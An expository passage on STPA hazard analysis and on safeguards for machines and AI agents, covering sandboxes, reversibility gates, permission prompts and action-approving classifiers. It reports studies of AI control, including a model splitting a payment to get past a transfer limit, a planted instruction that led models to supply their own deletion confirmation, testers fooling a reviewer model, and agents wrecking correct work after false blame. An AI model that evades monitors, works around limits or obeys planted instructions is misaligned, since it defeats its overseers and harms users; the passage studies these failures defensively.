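All four errors endanger the same worker, although those involving the door and the gas are errors of commission and those involving the robot and the alarm are errors of omission. Together they are also more dangerous than any one alone. An analyst who studied only the gas might count the alarm as a safeguard, because a worker who hears it can get out in time, but the same perception error that releases the gas also keeps the alarm silent.

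Now suppose that the aisle is empty during the fire but the camera has mistaken a coat on a hook for a person.

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the robot | – | It takes longer to get out of the way | – | It crawls until the error clears |
| Close the door | Smoke reaches people in the next aisle | – | It closes after smoke has got through | It stops halfway and leaves a gap |
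| Release the gas | The fire grows and spreads | – | It starts when the fire is too big to put out | It stops before the fire is out |
| Sound the alarm | – | Colleagues go in to look for someone | – | They keep searching when they should leave |

On an ordinary day, "occupied" is the better default for a broken camera, because it only slows the robot down. During a fire, neither default is safe, because "empty" may kill someone in the aisle and "occupied" lets the fire reach people elsewhere.

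### Context tables

Thomas (2013), a doctoral thesis with the same title as the earlier report, gives such tables a formal basis. A context is a combination of facts about the true situation, such as "fire, worker in the aisle". For each command, a context table lists every combination and records whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be. The table for the gas has four rows.

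| Fire? | Worker in the aisle? | Hazardous to release the gas? | Hazardous to withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Thomas's notation, slightly simplified, HP(a, c) is true if giving command a in context c leads to a hazard, and HNP(a, c) is true if not giving it does. R(a, c) is true if the controller's rule is to give the command in that context. A safe rule has to meet two conditions:

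if HP(a, c), then not R(a, c)

if HNP(a, c), then R(a, c)

In the last row of the gas table, releasing the gas and withholding it are both hazardous, so no rule can avoid both hazards, even with a perfect camera. Thomas's thesis describes a similar case in a nuclear power plant. Closing a steam valve can contain the leak from a ruptured tube, but it may also let the reactor overheat if the other support systems are inadequate. A program can find such conflicts but usually can't resolve them. Thomas advises engineers to look for a different design before they settle for the lesser hazard. In the warehouse, they might replace the gas with a water mist that is safe to breathe, so that the decision to release it would no longer depend on whether anyone was in the aisle.

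The same functions can be extended to false beliefs. If the true context is c but the controller believes it is b, the controller follows its rule for b and the world responds according to c. The result is unsafe if

(R(a, b) and HP(a, c)) or (not R(a, b) and HNP(a, c))

Suppose a worker is in the aisle during a fire, and the system detects the fire but registers the aisle as empty. The rule for a fire with an empty aisle is to release the gas, so R(a, b) is true. Releasing gas on a worker is hazardous, so HP(a, c) is also true, and the command is unsafe. If the aisle is empty but the system registers a worker, the rule is to withhold the gas, which lets the fire spread. A program could fill in the "given" and "not given" columns of both warehouse tables this way, but an analyst would have to add the timing.

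### Whether STPA already covers this

Someone who knows STPA could object that it already finds every cause in the warehouse tables, and for a single controller this is largely true. Thomas works through a train door controller and derives the false beliefs behind each hazardous command directly from the context tables. He also recommends collecting the beliefs that recur, so that analysts don't study the same one several times. He lists the false belief that the train is moving as a cause of three hazardous commands. One of these looks like a mistake, because in it the controller opens the doors of a moving train while believing that the train is moving. The other two are sound, because a controller that wrongly believes the train is moving won't reopen the doors for someone caught in them or open them in an emergency.

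The train example also shows why a full table is worth completing, because a default that looks safe for one command can be hazardous for another. Thomas first considers one command and suggests that a false belief that the train is *not* at a platform may be harmless, and that software could default to that belief when the sensor sends nothing. His table later lists the same belief as a reason the doors might stay shut on a person in the doorway.

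STPA treats a false belief as a cause of an unsafe command, and each command belongs to one controller, so a belief that several controllers share appears in several places in the analysis. In the warehouse, "aisle empty" would appear under the robot, the door, the extinguisher and the alarm. The four suppliers might each do a thorough analysis and never compare them. Leveson and Thomas's handbook describes different effects of the false belief that a landed aircraft is still in the air. In a worked example, this belief stops the automatic brakes from engaging, and in two real accidents it kept the thrust reversers from deploying. In one of those accidents, in Moscow in 2012, the pilots expected the reversers to work and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment. The handbook mentions these effects in different chapters, which is reasonable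 in a textbook, but separating them would be risky in an analysis of one aircraft.

A second pass, indexed by belief, could bring them together after the ordinary STPA is complete:

1. List every estimate that has more than one consumer.
2. For each way in which it can be wrong, collect all the unsafe commands it can cause, from every controller.
3. Treat them as happening at the same time, and check whether any safeguard relies on the same estimate.
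4. Rate the combination as well as the separate commands.

This method follows FMEA in starting with an error and working forwards to its effects, but it doesn't require a broken part. For the 737 MAX, the entry for "left angle of attack falsely high" would have listed the shaking column, the mismatched displays and the nose-down trim. In the third step, analysts would have asked how pilots would respond to all of them together. This is easy to say in hindsight, and engineers could also have found the combination with a thorough FMEA of the sensor.

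The index would probably help most when a new consumer is added to an old estimate. Earlier 737s had used the angle-of-attack sensor for years before Boeing connected MCAS to it. A team assessing only the new function is likely to look at what that function can do wrong, but with an index it would also have to reopen the sensor's entry and consider the new command alongside the old warnings.

### Keeping the tables finite

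A second pass could make the tables too large to be practical. With n yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ possible contexts. If the controller is wrong about one fact at a time, there are n × 2ⁿ pairs of true and believed contexts. Four facts give 64 pairs, and ten give 10,240. If any combination of facts can be wrong, four facts give 16 × 15 = 240 pairs. Analysts would have to check each pair against every command.

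Thomas has several ways to shrink context tables, and they would work here too:

- Analysts can merge rows. If a train is moving, keeping the doors shut is safe whatever the other three facts are, so one row replaces eight.
- They can use coarse values, such as "moving" and "stopped" in place of a speed.
- They can group causes that call for the same response, so that fire, smoke and toxic gas all count as "emergency".
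- They can write general rules and let a program fill in the table. In the nuclear example, one rule fills eight rows.

The second pass can also skip estimates that only one consumer uses, because the first pass has already covered them. This excludes many estimates in a system where most sensors serve one purpose, but far fewer in a driverless car, where nearly every function uses the same list of road users.

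The index should group estimates by source, not just by wording. If the robot and the extinguisher had separate cameras, a single entry for "aisle empty" would make a combined failure look more likely than it is, unless both cameras ran the same model and could both miss a worker in dark clothing.

None of these works measures how many hours a second pass would take or how many new hazards it would find. The case for a second pass is strongest where one estimate controls both a danger and the safeguard against it, as with the gas and the alarm. If each consumer's error does harm separately and no safeguard depends on the shared estimate, the ordinary tables may be enough.

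### STPA for AI systems

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, but these describe workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts rather than a systematic search for hazards. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried one systematic method, STPA, on a scenario from earlier research in which an AI agent that may not be trustworthy does research inside an AI company and has access to sensitive code. Automated monitors and a human reviewer check the agent's work, and a team can shut it down.

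The four types of unsafe control action apply easily to the shutdown. The team might leave the agent running while it leaks code, shut it down when nothing has leaked, shut it down too late, or keep it off longer than necessary. Another entry covers the software that passes the agent's work between the monitors and the reviewer. This software could fail to send suspicious work for review.

These entries appear under different controllers, but one false belief could cause two of them. If a monitor wrongly rates a piece of work as harmless, the software will not send it to the reviewer, and the team may see no reason for a shutdown. The reviewer and the shutdown would look like separate safeguards, but both may depend on the same rating. This connection is an inference from Mylius's tables, and a second pass would be a simple way to check for others.

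Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The evidence is one worked demonstration, not a comparison between teams using different methods. Mylius also expects a systematic method to let language models do more of the analysis, which would reduce the load on human experts.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that works this way. It creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. A language model must fill each entry or explain why it does not apply, which prevents accidental omissions. With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Its output covers losses, hazards, controllers, unsafe commands and safety constraints, but has no separate list of causes. STPA records false beliefs among the causes,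 so building a belief index would need another step.

Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. They found hazards such as an unlogged model call, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. They derived eight rules for running the tool from these hazards. When they had language models analyse the tool's design, a stronger pair of models recovered all eight rules and a weaker pair only three. Such an analysis may therefore look complete but have gaps that depend on which models are used. The researchers also report that an early result, in which the tool's coverage of these rules rose to 100%, disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

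One of their smaller findings, about naming, also applies to a belief index. When the tool compared two models' analyses by label, it reported total disagreement because the models had named the same controllers differently. Matching entries by shared words worked better, and matching by meaning raised the agreement by a further 43 to 61 percentage points. In the index, one supplier may write "aisle empty", another "zone clear" and a third "no person detected", and a search for the first phrase would miss the other two.

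### How good the evidence for STPA is

The strongest claims for STPA come from the people who developed it. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, often involving software or cases where nothing had failed, and that it took much less time and money. The most convincing evidence they mention comes from analyses of systems that had already had an accident the analysts did not know about. In some of these, only STPA found the cause. The handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for details and doesn't give the number of comparisons or name the people who carried them out.

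Their claim about cost also seems to conflict with the experience of Tetteh and colleagues, who favour the method but call it tedious and regard its cost as the main obstacle to wider use. Both views could be right if STPA costs less than a full set of older analyses but more than the informal workshops that many software companies hold now.

Mylius cites a pilot study of service reliability at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents if it had done the analysis in advance. That is a good result for a few months' work, but important defects are easier to recognise after they have caused an incident, and the study did not compare the analysis with another method given the same amount of time.

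In Thomas's newer procedure for finding causes, analysts begin with four broad classes of scenario and add detail only where they have not yet found a solution. They label each false belief and the ways it could arise, such as a default value that the controller holds before any feedback arrives. Thomas reports that in every trial over eight years, the procedure found causes that earlier work had overlooked, and that it produced less repetition. It takes longer to learn than the older procedure, and he is unsure whether it takes longer to carry out. If he is right, STPA as many teams have practised it missed causes, so a completed STPA may not list every false belief.

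The 737 MAX gives some support to broader analysis. After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA reviewed the whole trim system and found another possible fault, in the flight control computer. The fault was extremely unlikely, but if it had occurred, the aircraft's safety would have depended on how quickly the pilots reacted. Boeing added monitoring between the two computers to remove that dependence. But the review was not an STPA, and engineers who examine an aircraft after two fatal crashes may find more with any method.

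A belief index would not be hard to test fairly. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same completed STPA for a system with several shared sensors and ask only one group to index it by belief. They could then insert each false value into a simulator, count how many of the resulting combinations each group had predicted, and record the hours each group had spent.

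## Safeguards at the point of action and what they cost

A belief index lists the commands that one false value can trigger, but engineers still have to stop those commands or limit the damage. They can add safeguards at several points between the estimate and its effect, though each makes another kind of error more likely, often the opposite of the one it stops.

| Safeguard | Error it stops | Error it can create |
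|---|---|---|
| Plausibility check on the estimate | An impossible height shuts down the engines | The software rejects a true but surprising height |
| Separate evidence threshold for each action | Gas flows on weak evidence of a fire | Gas stays off in a real fire |
| Limit on force, speed or authority | A gripper crushes a hand | The gripper drops a heavy load |
| Reversible action | A wrong deletion destroys the only copy | Records that should be gone remain recoverable |
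| Independent confirmation | One faulty sensor triggers a command | An emergency response waits for a second sensor or a person |

### Checking the estimate

A plausibility check can reject impossible values or merely unlikely ones. A check for heights below the ground would have caught Schiaparelli's error without ever rejecting a correct height. Hakuto-R's filter rejected a real change in height because such a sudden change was unlikely.

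Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested two kinds of check on 9,930 computer commands of the sort AI agents write, four-fifths of them deliberately invalid. Checking that the program exists and the syntax is correct caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. Also comparing each command's options with the program's help text raised the catch rate to 95.8%, but the checker then rejected 10% of valid commands because its list of options was incomplete. Letting the most ambiguous type of option through reduced this to 7% without missing more errors, but none of the planted errors were of that type, so the test could not show whether this change would let real errors through.

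A command that deletes the wrong database is still valid, so it would pass all these checks. Iyer (2026) tested a similar check in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*. The check rejects calls to tools that don't exist and calls with details the tool doesn't accept. Of 400 scripted calls that gave one tool the details meant for another, 61 passed because both tools accepted those details.

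The form of a command can also include a check. Suppose someone adds a line near the top of a file after an agent has read it, so the agent is now wrong about what is on line 40. In Althoubi's tests, edits addressed by line number silently damaged 99.1% of files after a one-line shift. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never silently changed the wrong place. However, across all the disturbances tested, including indentation changes, these exact-text edits succeeded only 17.6% of the time and were otherwise refused. An agent can try again after a refusal, but it won't know to repair a silent error.

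### Asking for more evidence before some actions

The cost threshold described earlier implies that a destructive action should need stronger evidence than a harmless one. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested such a requirement on agents that had finished a task correctly and then received a message wrongly blaming their work for a later fault. Their files supported the original work, but the agents could not access the facts that would have settled the question. Depending on the model, agents damaged their correct work in 12.5% to 60% of runs.

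The table below shows what happened when the researchers added safeguards to two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3.

| Safeguard | Runs with damaged work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| An instruction to find new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work | 13.2% |
| Software that blocks destructive commands until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.9% |
| The same block, active only when the agent appears to accept false blame or ignore evidence | 10.8% |

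These are large reductions, but every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that refused to change anything would have scored perfectly. Mao and colleagues did not test how often the safeguards would block a necessary repair. The evidence also had to be in the agent's own files, so the instruction might delay a correct repair whenever the proof was in another company's system.

### Limits that hold when the belief is wrong

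A limit on force, speed or authority works even if the estimate is completely wrong. A gripper that can't squeeze harder than 20 N won't crush a hand, whatever its camera system detects, but it may drop a heavy, oily part.

The equivalent for a software agent is a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes one that controls where its coding agent can write, whether it can reach the network and which files stay protected. The agent can still mistakenly damage anything it is allowed to change inside the sandbox. The sandbox's actual permissions also have to match what its owner thinks they are. In the PocketOS incident, an access token allowed more than its owner realised.

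A limit sometimes prevents harm by accident. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, records an attempted $5 million transfer that failed only because the account didn't have enough money. A deliberate cap on transfer size would also have stopped it, but it would block legitimate payments of that size too.

A limit on each command is not enough if commands can repeat. MCAS on the 737 MAX had a limit on each movement but kept activating, and a model in the simulated bank got around the transfer limit by splitting a payment.

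### Actions that someone can undo

An undo period leaves time to discover a false belief, as Railway's 48-hour period would have done for PocketOS. But it can also cause harm when a company deletes customers' records to contain a leak, because the records stay recoverable for another two days.

Another option is to block actions that nobody can undo. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse an agent's proposed action. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and gives the whole sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. The gate requires a score of at least 0.8, so it would block an action whose reversal steps score 1, 0.9 and 0.7. The scores come from a hand-written table, which may be wrong, and the gate does not test whether the reversal would work.

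The researchers tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. On the airline tasks, it raised the average task-success score (out of 1) by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models but lowered it for the two stronger ones. On the shop tasks, it lowered the score for five of the six models, in one case from 0.46 to 0.21. It helped in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The gate's own score does not depend on whether the customer asked for the action, so the gate can block a requested cancellation as well as a mistaken one. Kang and colleagues note that task success does not measure how much harm the gate prevented.

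### A second sensor

Suppose a smoke detector has a 10% chance of being set off by steam from a shower and a 5% chance of missing a real fire. If detectors err independently, the rule for combining their signals determines which error becomes rarer.

| Rule | False alarm from steam | Missed fire |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two must agree | 1% | 9.75% |
| Either of two is enough | 19% | 0.25% |
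| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The same pair of detectors can therefore serve two devices under different rules. A gas valve could require both to trigger, while an alert to a guard could require only one. Three detectors reduce both errors, but the figures assume that the detectors err independently, and steam that reaches one detector on a bathroom ceiling will probably reach the one beside it. A heat detector would be a more useful second source than another smoke detector.

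### Whether consumers should share one estimate

Functions that share an estimate at least act on the same information, unlike the autothrottle and autopilot on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. A shared estimate is also easier to maintain, because engineers who find a bias can correct it in one place for all the functions that use it.

Separate controls can conflict even when each works as designed. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Either the application that runs the agent or the tool itself can ask a person to approve a deletion, but the tool cannot detect whether the application has already asked. The paper calculates that if every destructive tool without its own approval channel refused to act unless it could ask the user itself, then in 14.4% of tool-application pairings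 the user would approve the action in the application and the tool would still refuse it. The opposite problem already exists, since some tools skip confirmation because their developers expect the application to ask, and many applications don't.

The argument against sharing is that one error affects everything at once. In the warehouse fire, the same error released the gas and kept the alarm silent. Sharing also hides the error, because there is no separate source to check it against. Iyer points out that the tool checker and the program that scored it used the same list of tools, so neither could detect a mistake in the list.

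Some designers deliberately give a safeguard different information from the agent's. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a separate model that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. An outdated note about `orders_2` could therefore mislead the agent but not the classifier, which would never receive it. The classifier wouldn't receive a correct note either, and it can't tell whether the agent looked up or invented the number of a job it tries to cancel. Anthropic accepts these limitations because an attacker could use tool results to pass instructions to the classifier. The classifier also did worse on a test of unauthorised actions when it received the extra text.

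The two arguments apply to different parts of a system. Functions that must work together, such as thrust and pitch, benefit more from a shared estimate. A safeguard should have a separate source, because otherwise it is likely to fail along with the function it guards. The later 737 autothrottle software combines these ideas by comparing the two altimeters before it cuts the thrust. Designers still need a rule for when the sources disagree, and the two landers show that no one source is always the right one to trust.

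### Correcting perception while the machine runs

Engineers can also change the estimate just before the controller uses it. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) did this for a simulated car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. Their method corrects the car's estimates of its distance to the vehicle ahead, its distance from the centre of the lane, and its angle to the lane.

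1. Before use, they drove the simulated car for three hours in varied weather and recorded about 5,000 pairs of perceived and true states.
2. They trained a neural network to turn each perceived state into a set of true states that could have produced it.
3. During a drive, the software picks the riskiest state in that set and passes it to the controller as if it were the truth.

For example, if the car perceives a gap of 30 metres but the true gap could be anywhere from 22 to 35, the controller receives 22. The controller and the perception software stay the same.

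Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car always stays within a set of safe states if three assumptions hold. The true state must always be among those the network proposes, the controller must be safe when its information is perfect, and any command that keeps the car safe in one state must also keep it safe in a less risky one.

Three controllers were each tested in 18 combinations of road and weather, for a total of 54 cases. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure with the real perception software. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average than drives with perfect perception.

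The proof covers any controller that meets the assumptions, but the measured benefit varied by controller. Each of the three controllers had 15 unsafe cases, and the correction fixed all 15 for one, 12 for another and 6 for the third. Miao and colleagues attribute all 12 remaining failures to cases where the first assumption did not hold, because the true state was not in the set of states the network produced. On new data, that set included the true state 91.2% of the time. The controllers differed only in how they steered, so the third may have taken the car into positions that the training drives rarely covered. This explanation is a guess, but it suggests that a team should retest the correction after changing the controller.

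The third assumption is harder to meet than it looks. In the paper's simplest example, risk is the car's distance from the centre of the lane. A car that could be a metre to the left or right of the centre is equally at risk either way, but the two positions need opposite steering, so a command that corrects its position in one case may take it out of the lane in the other.

A second system that uses the same perception output can cause the same difficulty. The riskier state of the aisle is different for the warehouse cart than for the alarm for people working alone, so a correction towards the riskier state would have to give each a different answer. Even for one car, assuming a short gap and braking hard would not always be the safer choice if being hit from behind counted as unsafe. The simulation counted only lane departures and collisions with the vehicle ahead.

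### Four rules for a calendar agent

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose rules for which tools an agent may use and what data it may pass between them. In their example, an agent that resolves calendar clashes can list events, change them and send e-mails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The user agrees to move the meeting, and the agent's e-mail to colleagues about the change reveals the medical appointment.

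Doshi and colleagues use STPA to derive requirements that the agent keep private details out of its e-mails and tell everyone affected about a change. They then sort actions under four rules.

| Rule | Example | Type of error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Sending details of an event to people who are not attending it | Commission |
| Required | E-mailing every attendee after each change | Omission |
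| Freely allowed | Sending each attendee the first e-mail about a change without asking the user | Neither directly, though it avoids delay |
| Needing confirmation | Including private information in an e-mail | Commission, if the user notices the problem |

A ban can prevent only errors of commission. If the agent moved the meeting and told nobody, it would break no ban, but Bob would turn up at noon to an empty room. Only the requirement to e-mail the attendees prevents that. But a requirement can also cause an error of commission, for example by making the agent e-mail someone who has left the company because the list of attendees is out of date.

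The rules can also conflict. One cautious policy in the paper forbids the agent from sending any e-mail after listing the user's events. But the agent may have to list the events to find the clash, and then it could not notify Bob. The paper's alternatives include hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the e-mail and allowing only approved templates.

Software outside the agent would enforce the rules, so the agent could not ignore them. The software would rely on labels such as "private", "public" and "unsure". If a tool wrongly labelled the medical appointment "public", the e-mail could pass every check. The software would guarantee only how the agent handles labelled data, not that the labels are correct. The "unsure" label helps only when the system detects its uncertainty, in which case it can ask the user.

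Doshi and colleagues tested the approach on a formal model, a simplified description of the agent and its tools in a logical language called Alloy. A program searched every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules but found none with them, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. Doshi and colleagues have not tried the rules on a working agent. They plan to build the enforcement software and measure how tiresome users find the confirmation requests, because people who receive too many stop paying attention to them.

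### How often people and classifiers catch a mistake

Anthropic measured that loss of attention in an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In it, 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and had to approve its actions. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had run.

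The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose data was at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making the classifier the default. However, the fall from 17% to 5% is a comparison among the testers, and it is consistent with the warning about habituation.

The classifier also makes both kinds of mistake. In Anthropic's earlier tests, a fast first stage missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second stage to review the blocked actions reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%, but raised the share of unauthorised actions missed to 17%.

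Even if the two-stage classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks can be mistakes when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. The classifier would stop about 8 of them and also block about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. That may be acceptable, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task. A similar error rate would be much worse for a brake that stops a car on a motorway.

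OpenAI combines a sandbox with a separate reviewing model. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the reviewer checked the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer method after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In artificial tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went too far. The researchers say the reviewer provides no firm guarantee and that testers had misled it into approving commands.

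Classifiers do worse when the scope of a task is unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's classifier in April on tasks that were deliberately vague about the target or level of risk. Of the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70% of the risky ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. More than a third of all actions were edits to project files, which the system allows without sending them to the classifier. These tasks were much harder than ordinary work, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. The results are still relevant because an agent is likely to fill the gaps in a vague request with false beliefs.

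Asking people for approval more often also means asking them about more actions that are not destructive. Yao and colleagues found that in 60.7% of pairings of a destructive tool with an open-source application, nothing required a person to approve the action. If applications asked about every tool not marked as safe, this would fall to 5.4%, but for tools that only looked destructive, the share of pairings in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. If the tools instead refused whenever they could not ask the user themselves, no destructive action would go ahead without approval, but 71% of the pairings would end in a refusal.

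Some tools accept a confirmation that the model can supply itself, so the confirmation is not an independent check. Yao and colleagues gave low-cost models a planted instruction to delete a note through such a tool. In 127 of 169 attempts, the model supplied the confirmation, which the instruction had not mentioned, and the deletion went through.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports that some agents ask questions they could already answer from the evidence, while others reveal a problem too late. In one part of the test, 63% of the runs in which a model went ahead with an irreversible cancellation ended with a message that mentioned another matching record.

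People may pay more attention to a few larger decisions than to many small ones. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents but only 3% of its requests to take single actions, though this may be because plans contain more to object to. A good plan can still rest on a false belief. A user who approves "delete the old test databases" can't know that `orders_2` will be one of them unless the plan names it and gives some evidence of what it contains.
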